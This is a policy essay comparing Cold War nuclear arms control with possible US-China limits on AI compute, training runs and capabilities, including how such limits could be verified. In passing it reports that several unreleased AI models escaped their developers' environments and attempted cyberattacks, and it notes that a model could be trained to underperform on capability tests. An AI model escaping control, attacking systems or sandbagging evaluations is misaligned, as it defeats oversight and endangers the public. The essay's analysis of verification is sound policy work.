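The United States now faces two nuclear rivals, and its officials find equality with one of them inadequate. The Soviet Union made a similar case for "equal security" in the 1970s, because it too had more than one nuclear rival. The Soviet argument was better than Americans admitted at the time.

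Trump, Putin and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. According to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), they set no timetable and did not mention negotiations on a three-way treaty. In early December no two of them were holding talks on limits.

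### Why China refuses equal limits

China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, the United States 5,042 and Russia 5,420, according to Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates cited in Vesti.az's *Китай отверг предложение об участии в трехстороннем ядерном разоружении* (2026). On 16 October a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said that China's forces were not remotely on the scale of the other two. She said it was therefore unfair, unreasonable and impossible to ask China to join disarmament talks at this stage, and that the United States had a special duty to disarm first. Sputnik, the Russian state agency, reported her remarks in *特朗普称正与中俄磋商无核化问题，中国外交部回应* (2026).

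When forces differ this much, any equal ceiling creates a problem for at least one country. A limit of 620 warheads would make the United States scrap 4,422, or 88 percent of its total, and Russia 4,800. A limit of 5,000 would hardly affect the two larger powers and would let China build an arsenal eight times its present size. New START's limit of 1,550 deployed warheads would not restrain China this decade either. *Donald Trump's Nuclear Dream Plays Right Into China's Hands* (Feng, 2026) reports that the Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030.

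A freeze would avoid having to choose a number. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association proposes that the United States, Russia and China, along with Britain and France, freeze the size of their nuclear forces while they negotiate. This would resemble the 1972 freeze that led Jackson to demand equality, but the gap would be far larger. The United States would have about eight times as many warheads as China, so China would have much more reason to object than Jackson did.

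China has traditionally refused to discuss limits until the United States and Russia make deep cuts. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that Xi did not repeat this condition in Shenzhen. The omission may be significant, but his spokeswoman had ruled out talks less than five weeks earlier.

Trump's remarks that morning suggest that the condition survives in another form. He told Fox News that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, and that this was hard for him to do. If his account is right, the Chinese were proposing the kind of trade Kissinger favoured, American cuts in exchange for a Chinese freeze, rather than parity. The United States would still have about 3,000 warheads, nearly five times as many as China.

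Feng argues, less generously, that Beijing uses the promise of talks to win concessions and has no intention of accepting limits. William Alberque, a former NATO official whom Cook interviewed, saw "no real chance" of China entering arms control. China may also want to narrow the gap before it negotiates, since a country that expects to have more weapons in a few years has a reason to wait. The Soviet Union accepted equal ceilings in 1974 only after it had caught up in launchers.

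### Was equality necessary?

After 1972 no president sent the Senate an unequal nuclear treaty with Moscow, so we can't be sure whether it would have approved one. The best evidence that it would have refused is that Kissinger advised Ford in 1974 to hold out for equal numbers, even though Kissinger thought an extra 200 Soviet launchers would be harmless. Senators did accept unequal limits in the Interim Agreement, but those limits were to last only five years and came with a promise of new weapons. For a long-term treaty, equality was probably a political requirement in Washington.

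McGuire finds that governments made strategic arms agreements either when they were already at overall parity or after one of them had concluded that it could not win. If he is right, equal limits mostly came after equal strength, or after a leader like Gorbachev had decided to give up a lead. This makes it harder to tell how much equal limits helped get treaties accepted. There are only a handful of treaties, nearly all between the same two countries, which is too little evidence to determine whether equal limits or the circumstances mattered more.

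The negotiations still give some reason to think that equal limits helped. In 1974 they let Ford and Brezhnev reach an agreement without first settling how many launchers a lead in MIRVs was worth. In 1987 and 1991 they let Gorbachev cut far more than the United States under identical terms. In each case, though, either the two sides already had broadly similar forces or one leader was willing to cut more than the other. Neither condition now holds between the United States and China, and an equal limit on warheads would either require the United States to give up most of its arsenal or leave China free to keep building.

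## What could be made equal in an AI agreement?

The SALT negotiators counted launchers because satellites could see them. Governments that wanted equal limits on AI would have to choose what to limit. They could limit each country's total computing capacity, the size of any single training run, what a model can do in tests, or how fast any of these grows. They could also give each country the same safety duties without setting numerical limits. The United States is far ahead of China in computing capacity but only months ahead in the quality of its best models, so the choice of what to limit would largely decide which country had to give something up.

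### The starting positions

AI companies use computing capacity, or "compute", to train models and then to run them. Training a model takes an enormous number of calculations on data. Running the finished model to answer questions or do work is what engineers call inference. Both use specialised chips, which differ greatly in speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that analysts compare these chips in "H100-equivalents", dividing each chip's peak speed by that of the H100, a chip made by the American company Nvidia.

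Nobody outside the two governments knows the national totals, and the governments may not know them either. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) put the American advantage at about nine to one in October. Two weeks later, Dan Wang put it at roughly seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. An earlier survey of known machines, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found about 75 percent of their combined performance in the United States and 15 percent in China, a ratio of five to one.

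The gap between the largest sites is wider. Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, owns a campus in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI, estimated that the campus had 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The study found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed the Huawei campus.

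The gap in new chips is even wider. In testimony to Congress, Feith cited an estimate that the United States would produce 43 to 111 times as much advanced AI computing capacity as Huawei in 2026. China's total is less far behind because much of its compute comes from sources other than Huawei. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee that Chinese-made chips had 41 percent of China's market in 2025, and that Huawei sold about half of those (Chan 2026). Chinese companies bought most of the rest from abroad, and they also smuggled chips and rented others in other countries.

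The best Chinese models are much closer to the American ones than these ratios suggest. Wang put the American lead at six to nine months. Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, cited an Epoch AI estimate that Chinese models had lagged by seven months on average since 2023. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that the lag might reach nine months.

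The US lead is small when measured by test scores. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence analysts had put the average gap at 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, and that it fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June. By October it was around 3 percent, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This can be consistent with a lag of nine months, because a lab may need most of a year to gain the last few percent on a hard test. As with missiles in 1974, each side can choose a measure that suits its argument.

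### Total compute

A ceiling on each country's total compute would be the closest equivalent to the SALT ceilings on launchers. It would limit how many models a country could train and run at the same time.

Suppose the leader has 10 units of compute and the follower has 1, which is slightly more unequal than Parrack's estimate. Assume also that a unit is worth the same to both, that neither cheats, and that the follower can get the chips it is allowed.

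| Rule | Leader | Follower | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit, today | 10 | 1 | 9 units, or ten to one |
| Cap of 12 | 10, rising to 12 | 1, rising to 12 | Unchanged today, but can disappear |
| Cap of 5 | 5 | 1, rising to 5 | Falls to 4 units, then can disappear |
| Cap of 1 | 1 | 1 | Disappears at once |
| Growth of 50 percent a year, after two years | 22.5 | 2.25 | 20.25 units, still ten to one |

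The cap of 12 would not require either country to scrap anything. But if both would otherwise double their compute every year, the leader would reach the cap in about three months and the follower only after three and a half years. By then the leader would have had 120 units without an agreement, so the cap would have made it give up nine-tenths of the compute it expected to have. SALT II required the United States to give up very little because its force was hardly growing.

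The cap of 5 would require the leader to switch off half its chips and let the follower grow fivefold, which would take just over two years at the same rate. A cap of 1 would require the leder to give up 90 percent of its chips and the follower to give up only future growth. Equal percentage growth would keep the ratio at ten to one but widen the gap from 9 units to more than 20. Equal percentage cuts, which Jeremy Stone wanted to add to SALT II, would also preserve the ratio but would narrow the gap. If both countries cut by half, the leader would have 5 units and the follower 0.5.

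The assumption that the follower can get the chips is doubtful. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-speed memory as China could supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. So for some years China's right to grow to an equal ceiling might be as theoretical as Nixon thought the American right to 2,500 launchers was.

A count of chips also doesn't measure how skillfully engineers use them. Chan describes how Chinese labs have made up for scarce hardware by building models that activate only some of their parts for each word, and by storing the models' numbers less precisely to save memory. The labs also train on the outputs of better American models (distillation), though Chan thinks this explains only part of their progress.

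A national total also does not show how many companies share it. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, far less than nine times, and that this makes its research perhaps 1.9 times as fast. If China pooled its chips in one project and the United States did not, equal national totals could leave each American lab well behind the Chinese project.

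The negotiators would then have to decide which country each chip counted towards. A Chinese company can rent American chips in a third country over the internet, so the same chip could count for the country where it stands, the country whose company owns it or the country whose company uses it. Owner and user can differ even within the United States. Epoch AI lists SpaceX's AI division as the owner of Colossus 1, another site in Tennessee, but Anthropic as its user. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes a bill in Congress that would extend export controls to remote access and make cloud companies verify who their customers are. An agreement that counted chips by user would need similar checks in every country with large data centres. Without them, a country could keep to its ceiling at home and rent more chips abroad. Leaving those chips out of the count would matter at least as much as leaving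 out American aircraft in Europe did under SALT.

### The largest training run

Most published drafts limit the computation used to train a single model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are individual steps of arithmetic. This is a symmetric cap in the simplest sense, because the same number applies to a country with a million chips and to one with a thousand.

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants governments to halt work on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at all intellectual tasks. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposed these limits for every party:

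- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP, a trillion trillion operations.
- Training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval and monitoring, and may use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further.
- Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a monitored facility.

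The United States and China would start as the only two members of an executive council. Every decision would require both to agree, and either could veto proposals from the technical staff, so they would have equal power over the rules regardless of how many chips each had.

The cap of 10^24 operations is low: DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation to train. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious number because nobody knows what scale of training would produce dangerous abilities. At full theoretical speed, the Horinger campus could reach the cap in about three and a half hours, and Colossus 2 could reach it in a quarter of an hour. The American advantage in chips would therefore not help American labs train a larger model. If the only limit were on each run, however, they could still use their extra chips to try many more ideas at once,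 which is one reason for the approvals and the list of methods.

The draft leaves companies largely free to run existing models, so American companies could keep running their better models on far more chips, while Chinese companies could not legally train a model on the same scale to catch up. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan. The United States would lose its lead in the ability to keep building better models, but the identical thresholds would preserve much of its lead in existing models, at least until Chinese labs found ways to copy or match them with less training.

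Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. If that continued, in a little over four years a training run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to need no approval, could achieve what takes 10^24 FLOP today. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the computation needed about sevenfold. The draft therefore also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence. Such research would be much harder to check than a training run.

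Better methods also affect whether an equal cap produces equal models. At the same threefold rate, a seven-month lead in methods is equivalent to having 1.9 times as much computation. The American lead probably comes from both better methods and more chips. For new models, an equal cap would remove the part that comes from chips but leave the part that comes from methods, which satellites cannot detect.

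Other proposals use the same unit but set very different limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an early draft for a worldwide moratorium, was based partly on the treaties against nuclear proliferation and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such plans, describes Bilge's proposal to ban development above 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP, 25 times MIRI's limit, and reserve models above 10^23 for a joint international laboratory. Miotti and Wasil would give a multinational consortium the sole right to train above 10^24. Under both plans, national labs would face the same limit, and a shared institution would own the largest permitted models.

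Verifying a limit on training would depend on monitoring the chips. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is why MIRI's draft can exempt smaller clusters. In larger ones, inspectors would first have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one. Scher and colleagues think inspectors would need continuing physical access until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms in the chips.

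### What a model can do

Arms controllers care about compute only because of what it lets a model do. The two governments could therefore agree that neither would build or release a model able, for example, to help a beginner make a biological weapon. The limit would apply however the model acquired the ability, so neither government could get around it with better methods, rented chips or distillation. The review describes a proposal of this kind by Cass-Beggs and others to prohibit development above an "unacceptable risk" threshold until adequate controls exist.

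Governments can test a model only after someone has built it. Scher and colleagues point out that researchers cannot reliably predict when dangerous abilities will appear, and they want governments to stop before that point. A test can also miss an ability that shows up only when users give the model better tools or instructions. A government could also train a model to do badly on the test, or submit a weaker one.

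General scores would be a poor basis for a limit. Bloomberg's estimate of the gap fell by a third in one month, after a Chinese company's model reached the top of a coding ranking. A limit based on such a ranking might be out of date before a legislature voted on it.

Testers from the other country would also need close access to the models, which are among each country's most valuable secrets. A limit on capability is therefore probably the hardest to check, even though capability is the best measure of the danger.

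### The rate of growth

With a limit on growth, the two countries would not have to choose a ceiling. If both could add 50 percent to their compute each year, neither would have to scrap anything, and both would have more time to deal with each new generation of models. This limit would slow the leader considerably. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is more than threefold growth a year.

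The limit would also be strict for the follower, which could never catch up, and awkward for a country whose compute is concentrated in a few places. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, a running record of the site, lists its capacity as 41,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026 and 81,000 in August, after a single new building opened. An annual growth limit of 50 percent would have forced Huawei to leave much of that building empty, or Beijing to offset the excess at other sites.

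To check a growth rate, a government needs two estimates good enough to compare. Cottier and Bye's range for Horinger runs from 36,000 to 141,000, which is so wide that a 50 percent increase could easily go undetected. Some errors would be the same each year and cancel out, but errors about which chips were in a new building would not.

Parrack would slow progress by capping the compute that labs use for research and development, while letting them continue to sell the use of their models. He was considering how much the United States could give up, but his arithmetic also shows that an equal cap of this kind would not limit the compute used to run models. Suppose the United States has 9 units of compute and China has 1. If each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 units left to run models and China has 0.5. The American advantage in running models is then 17 to 1, nearly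 twice the original ratio.

### The same safety duties

The two governments could also promise to follow the same procedures without limiting what either may build. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through an example in which each country would declare in advance any training run above an agreed size, and no such run could go ahead without monitoring. Labs and cloud companies would keep records that were hard to falsify. A joint secretariat would compare those records with lists of chips and ask for access if the two did not match.

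Such duties are equal from the first day, because neither country has to give up a chip or a model. But they govern only conduct and don't reduce one country's lead over the other. Daley calls an agreement to give warning weaker than a cap but still useful, because each government would be less likely to be surprised by the other. The SALT promise not to interfere with each other's satellites was a duty of this sort, equally useful to both governments whatever missiles each had.

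If an agreement set a threshold for the size of training runs, labs could still improve a model through many small runs below it. A duty to declare training would not cover a finished model running on a million chips. A duty to test models for dangerous abilities would cover more, but outsiders would find it harder to confirm that a company had done the tests well than that it had done them at all.

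### The objection that AI cannot be counted

All of these proposals assume that governments can find something to count. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, deny it. They argue that treating AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and diplomats can cap is a "category error". One model can write a legal brief in the morning and a fraudulent email at noon, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. Countries compete in hours of chip time, in trained models and in engineers, and in their view "none of these are amenable to inspections or ceilings." (Anthropic's model Claude wrote most of this part of the article, as they disclose.)

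They are right that nobody can count what a model is for, but a limit can instead count something that large-scale AI needs, as SALT counted launchers instead of warheads. Training the largest models takes thousands of expensive chips, which need buildings, electricity and cooling.

Cottier and Bye showed how much an outsider can learn from the cooling alone. They bought satellite photographs of Horinger and counted the cooling units on each roof. They used the units' type and size to estimate how much heat the equipment could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could use. They left out one group of buildings that had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. Blurred colours on some of the fans showed that the blades were turning. They then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside, and estimated that there were about 105,000 of one model and 8,000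 of an older one.

Two people made this count from commercial photographs, without help from Huawei. The top of their range is nearly four times the bottom, whereas American intelligence in 1972 could give a single figure for Soviet ICBM launchers. Declared inventories and inspectors could narrow the range at known sites, but hidden sites are the larger problem. To show why hidden sites are a worry, Dodge and Hochberg cite a Singapore case in which prosecutors charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and a Reuters review that found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking such chips through cloud services.

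Such leaks matter more when the cap is low. A thousand smuggled H100s would be negligible in a total of several million, but at full speed they could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in twelve days. A low cap such as MIRI's therefore requires a nearly complete inventory of the world's AI chips, as Scher and colleagues accept. They want intelligence agencies and police to locate existing chips, and they would trace new ones from the few factories able to make them.

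Dodge and Hochberg's own plan, which would deny China advanced hardware, cloud access and even "the chips already in the wild", needs some of the same tracking. They could answer that the United States can police its own exports without trusting China. That is a real difference, but it concerns trust, and the answer undercuts their claim that the inputs to AI cannot be counted.

Their objection is much stronger for trained models and for knowledge. A thief can copy a model without a training run, and an inventory of chips would not reveal the copy. Scher and colleagues hope to monitor researchers through interviews and whistleblowers, since they think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Such monitoring might reveal a large secret project, but it could not limit what people know.

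Better monitoring would also expose more of what each country wants to hide, because the records that prove a lab is obeying a limit may reveal how it trains its models. Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year and Washington asked for seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests, which would have required inspectors.

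## Would equal AI limits be acceptable in Washington and Beijing?

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. They agreed to hold talks on AI, to open a channel for AI incidents and, by the American account, to keep people involved in major military operations. They set no numerical limits. Identical limits would have some of the advantages they had in 1974, but the United States and China are much further apart in AI than the superpowers were in launchers. An equal cap low enough to restrain the United States would take away much of its lead, while terms that preserved the lead would require China to accept second place.

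### Why identical terms appeal

Identical terms would let both governments sign as equals, which matters a good deal in Beijing. After Trump's visit in May, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that "equal-footed consultation is the only right approach" to trade disputes, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026). He also said that each country must respect the other's right to development. He seems unlikely to defend an agreement that gave China a tenth of the American allowance.

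China's handling of American chips suggests that this is more than rhetoric. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that in May the US Commerce Department approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. An H200 does arithmetic about as fast as an H100, so the full 750,000 would have had roughly nine times the estimated capacity of Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. But the sellers had to pay part of the revenue to the US government and send the chips through the United States for testing. According to the article, accepting these conditions could amount to recognising Washington's authority over the supply chain.

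In November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of "a paucity of orders" for the H200, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Wounded pride may be part of the reason, but Beijing also wants customers for its own chipmakers. Still, China seems willing to go without useful hardware when only the United States sets the terms.

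Identical limits are also easier to defend in a legislature. Ford could explain the Vladivostok accord with two numbers, and a president could explain an equal cap on training runs with one. Negotiators also would not have to decide how many chips a seven-month lead in methods is worth, which would be even harder than deciding how many MIRVed missiles a silo is worth.

The risks of AI give both countries a further reason to accept limits. A Soviet missile threatened Americans and protected Russians, but a model that escaped its developers' control, or helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, could harm both countries wherever it was made. A government that believed this would expect to gain some safety by limiting itself, and might worry less about whether the other side had given up as much, but one that doubted it would see limits only as a loss of its lead.

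### The ceiling and the chips to reach it

A freeze at the American level looks like the least disruptive equal cap. Neither country would have to switch anything off, and the trailing country would catch up in a little over three years if it doubled its compute every year.

Equal limits would let the follower catch up if it could get the chips, which for China depends largely on American export controls. If the controls stayed in place, China could remain second for many years even though the text treated both countries identically. Lifting them would mean that the United States was in effect promising not to advance until China caught up.

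The two governments therefore could not judge whether an equal cap was fair without discussing export controls. Each has reason to resist the other's agenda. American officials want to discuss safety and leave the controls alone, while the Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks.

### McGuire's case for widening the lead first

Chris McGuire, who led American policy on AI and China in President Joe Biden's National Security Council, thinks the two countries will eventually need an agreement but cannot get a good one now. In his September article for the Council on Foreign Relations, he argues that both governments care about AI risks but care more about being ahead. He says China still believes it can overtake the United States, so it will not agree to stop trying.

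He bases this on the history of arms control. By his account, the leader has never given up its overall advantage in an agreement between states of unequal strength on a strategically critical technology, and no such agreement has held back the weaker state until that state decided it had lost the race. He concludes that if Washington wants both a deal and its lead, it must first convince Beijing that China cannot catch up.

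In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, written before the May summit, McGuire saw three ways to change Beijing's mind. The United States could relax its export controls, let China catch up and hope it then behaved well. It could wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban missile crisis to frighten both governments. Or it could apply "maximum pressure" by closing the gaps that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle American chips.

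He preferred the pressure, and estimated that it could extend the American lead from eight months to eighteen or twenty-four. China would then welcome even modest limits on American AI, and would be more likely to comply because it would expect superior American models to detect any cheating.

Part of McGuire's evidence is the only previous official US-China dialogue on AI, held in Geneva in May 2024. He says the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The Fudan researchers describe the same meeting as in-depth, professional and constructive. McGuire's account is more specific, but he had helped make the policy on chip controls.

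### Does the nuclear record bear him out?

One early case supports him strongly. In 1945 only the United States had atomic bombs. *The Path to AI Arms Control*, an essay that Kissinger co-wrote near the end of his life, recalls that the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, proposed sharing the monopoly with Stalin and Churchill. A committee under Dean Acheson then planned an international authority that would be the sole owner of atomic weapons. Under the version that Washington took to the United Nations in 1946, the United States would have given up its bombs, but only once inspection was working. Moscow preferred to catch up, so it refused and tested its own bomb in 1949.

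The test ban of 1963 fits less well. McGuire lists it among the agreements made at overall parity, but at the end of 1962 the United States had about seven times as many strategic warheads as the Soviet Union. Soviet leaders had not concluded that the race was lost, since their major missile build-up was just beginning. McGuire points out that both countries had already run very many tests and collected the data. They could also keep testing underground. The treaty therefore does not refute his claim that followers refuse to be held back, but it shows that a country far behind will sign an identical rule if the rule leaves it room to catch up.

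The 1974 limit of 1,320 MIRVed missiles supports the same conclusion. The Soviet Union was well behind in MIRVs when it accepted the same ceiling as the United States, and that ceiling was far above the number of MIRVed missiles the Soviets had deployed.

The United States accepted equal limits in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty even though it had the better technology for shooting down missiles. McGuire argues that American officials could give up this lead because it was of little use: they expected the Soviets to overwhelm any defence by building more missiles, which were comparatively cheap. American officials might come to see a lead in AI the same way if they believed that the labs could not control the next generation of models, since being the first to build such a model would then be a doubtful advantage. McGuire takes the labs' warnings seriously, but assumes that both governments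 will continue to put leadership first.

His claim about the past therefore mostly holds in its narrow form, but the remedy he draws from it has weaker support. When the United States was far ahead in 1962, Soviet leaders responded by building missiles as fast as they could. Gorbachev, the main example of a rival who gave up, did so a quarter of a century later, when his country was running out of money.

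China has so far reacted to the chip controls more as Khrushchev's successors reacted to American missiles, by trying to catch up. Bessent said the Chinese were trying to build their own "chip stack", but thought they were probably many years behind. *Before parity*, an essay published by the China Books Review before the Beijing summit, warns that China has more reason for sabotage the further behind it thinks it is.

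McGuire answers part of this well by pointing out that the Soviet Union did not need American parts to build its missiles, while Chinese AI companies still depend heavily on American chips. He estimated in May that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026. Limiting chip sales can therefore put pressure on China faster than an arms race would.

Success might also make an agreement less likely. McGuire acknowledges that after such a campaign China would have "little leverage" in the negotiations, and a larger American lead would give an American president less reason to accept any limit on it. McGuire's plan depends on the American government fighting hard for a two-year lead and then agreeing to restrain itself.

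The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 is a partial exception to his rule. On the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, he and his colleague Sebastian Mallaby considered whether the treaty could become a model for AI safety in two or three years. It is openly unequal, because five countries may keep nuclear weapons and all other members renounce them. Most of the members that renounced them were not in an arms race, and in return they received help with civilian nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. India called the treaty discriminatory and refused to join.

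In an AI version, the United States and China would presumably both belong to the privileged group. They could have equal status within it, which would suit Beijing's wish for recognition, but that would not settle how much either could build. Mallaby wants to move faster than McGuire. In a New York Times op-ed summarised by The Wire China, he argued that the chip controls had failed and that Washington and Beijing should reach a safety agreement, as the Cold War rivals did.

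### Trade pressure

By early October the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for slower development. Several unreleased models had escaped the companies' closed environments, reached the open internet and attempted cyberattacks. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) asked how Washington could get Beijing to slow down too.

Goldstein and Salib agree with McGuire that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. McGuire would persuade China that it cannot win the race before seeking a deal. Goldstein and Salib want the United States to be ready to throttle trade with China, and to use that threat to get a mutual agreement. Because the threat would make it more expensive for China to keep racing, Washington could begin negotiating at once, and Xi could sign without admitting that China had lost.

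But China can restrict trade too. In 2025 it limited exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for magnets and electronics, in response to American tariffs. The White House was still trying to bring shipments back to "appropriate levels" the following September, as Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. In 2026 Trump also extended the trade truce and agreed to lower some tariffs, so threatening a new trade war over AI would put his own agreements at risk.

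A threat might get China to sign without making second place any more tolerable, and China would then have a reason to leave the agreement as soon as it could do without American trade. But the word "permanently" allows for a temporary gap, so China might accept a lower limit for a few years if the text set a date for equality. American negotiators proposed something similar in October 1974. Such a treaty would be difficult to accept in Washington, where the president would have to defend naming the year in which the American advantage would end.

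In her Bloomberg column *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Catherine Thorbecke (2026) argues that AI should be kept out of the trade dispute altogether and that existential risks should not become bargaining chips. She would count the talks as a success if each government simply learned what the other feared and was doing about it, so that suspicion did not become an excuse for recklessness.

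### Promises that leave the gap alone

Several other writers would also avoid the question of who leads. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* criticises McGuire for treating the dialogue as an arms control negotiation aimed at mutual limits on development. It notes that Trump had signed an executive order under which AI companies would work with the government to manage the risks of their models, and that this gave American officials something to contribute to the dialogue.

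China could offer measures of its own. Each government would regulate its own companies and tell the other what it was doing, without needing a treaty. Reagan and the Soviets similarly kept to most of SALT II for years, though it was never ratified. Either side could also stop whenever it liked, as Reagan did in 1986.

A column in Townhall proposes a "competition floor", with joint guardrails against weaponised and runaway AI and unrestrained competition above them. The United States would secure the guardrails by using its control over inputs that China needs. Neither country would lose its position, provided they could agree on where to set the floor. But a rule against runaway AI might well require limits on the most advanced training runs, which would reopen the argument over which country leads.

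*Before parity* proposes a rule in response to Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at finding software flaws that one analyst likened it to an atomic bomb for cyberwarfare. A developer whose model crossed a defined threshold above the state of the art would observe a "catch-up period", during which others could repair their defences. Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model overtook the American ones.

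The rule has the same form as Fred Iklé's "equal rights unequally exercised". The wording is the same for both countries, but for now only the United States would have to wait. A delay of a few weeks would only slightly reduce its lead, which is measured in months, and in return it would get a Chinese promise that would become valuable if China pulled ahead. China would get better-protected software in the meantime. The threshold is the weak point, because someone would have to decide how dangerous a model was before its release, and a government could easily persuade itself that its own model fell just short.

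The essay's reading of history is close to McGuire's. It predicts no credible talks on controlling AI until China has comparable capabilities. But it concludes that the United States should establish some rules while it is still ahead and can offer restraint voluntarily.

The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) goes further than these and proposes that the two governments discuss slowing the most advanced AI development. It suggests they begin by defining urgent safety concerns and sharing research.

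### Chinese objections and Chinese worries

Chinese commentators have expressed considerable suspicion about why the stronger party wants limits. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned before the September summit that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Such critics could cite Bessent, who said in May that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that it would put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world".

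Other commentators in Chinese state media were more confident. In July, after China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries, Asia Times reported their claim that Trump had asked for talks because he feared China was gaining the upper hand. If Chinese officials believe this, they have the same reason to put off limits on AI as on nuclear weapons, since they would expect better terms later.

McGuire adds that leading strategists in the Chinese army have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington hastened the Soviet decline. He offers this as evidence of Beijing's scepticism, but it also counts against his own plan. He hopes that Chinese leaders will one day make the choice Gorbachev made, which their strategists seem to regard as a mistake to avoid.

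The Fudan researchers' complaint about export controls is more concrete. They doubt that China would accept "conditional approval" for chip purchases in place of fair access to the market. They think China is equally unlikely to build critical computing systems on foreign supplies that Washington can cut off. On this view, an equal ceiling would give China a right it could not use if the United States kept its chip controls.

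Chinese leaders also express concern about losing control of AI. In Shenzhen in November, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. There is no particular reason to doubt his sincerity, since a government so attached to political control has an interest in controllable machines. But wanting AI under human control does not commit Xi to capping compute, and McGuire believes fear of falling further behind drives Chinese policy much more.

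China's interest in an equal cap would depend heavily on its level. A low cap would restrict China's own development, but it would restrict the United States far more and do more to close the gap between them than anything Chinese companies could build in a year. In relative terms, it might be the best offer Beijing could get. It would also require foreign inspectors in Chinese data centres, and American consent, which would be harder to obtain.

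### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

The three meetings produced the following on AI:

- **Beijing, 13–15 May.** The leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue. A Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed it on 19 May in answer to a question, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Wang's long briefing on the summit had not mentioned AI at all.
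- **Washington, 23–25 September.** They formally established the dialogue, to exchange views on risks and benefits, and set the next round for November. They also agreed on a communication channel for AI incidents, as Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced. Economic officials had met in New York beforehand to discuss sharing information and early warnings, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.
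- **Shenzhen, 19 November.** Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI* (2026) also reports an agreement on basic safety guardrails.

None of these sets a cap, a threshold or a rate of growth. They impose the same duties on both countries, and the two governments could accept them easily because neither had to give up any chips.

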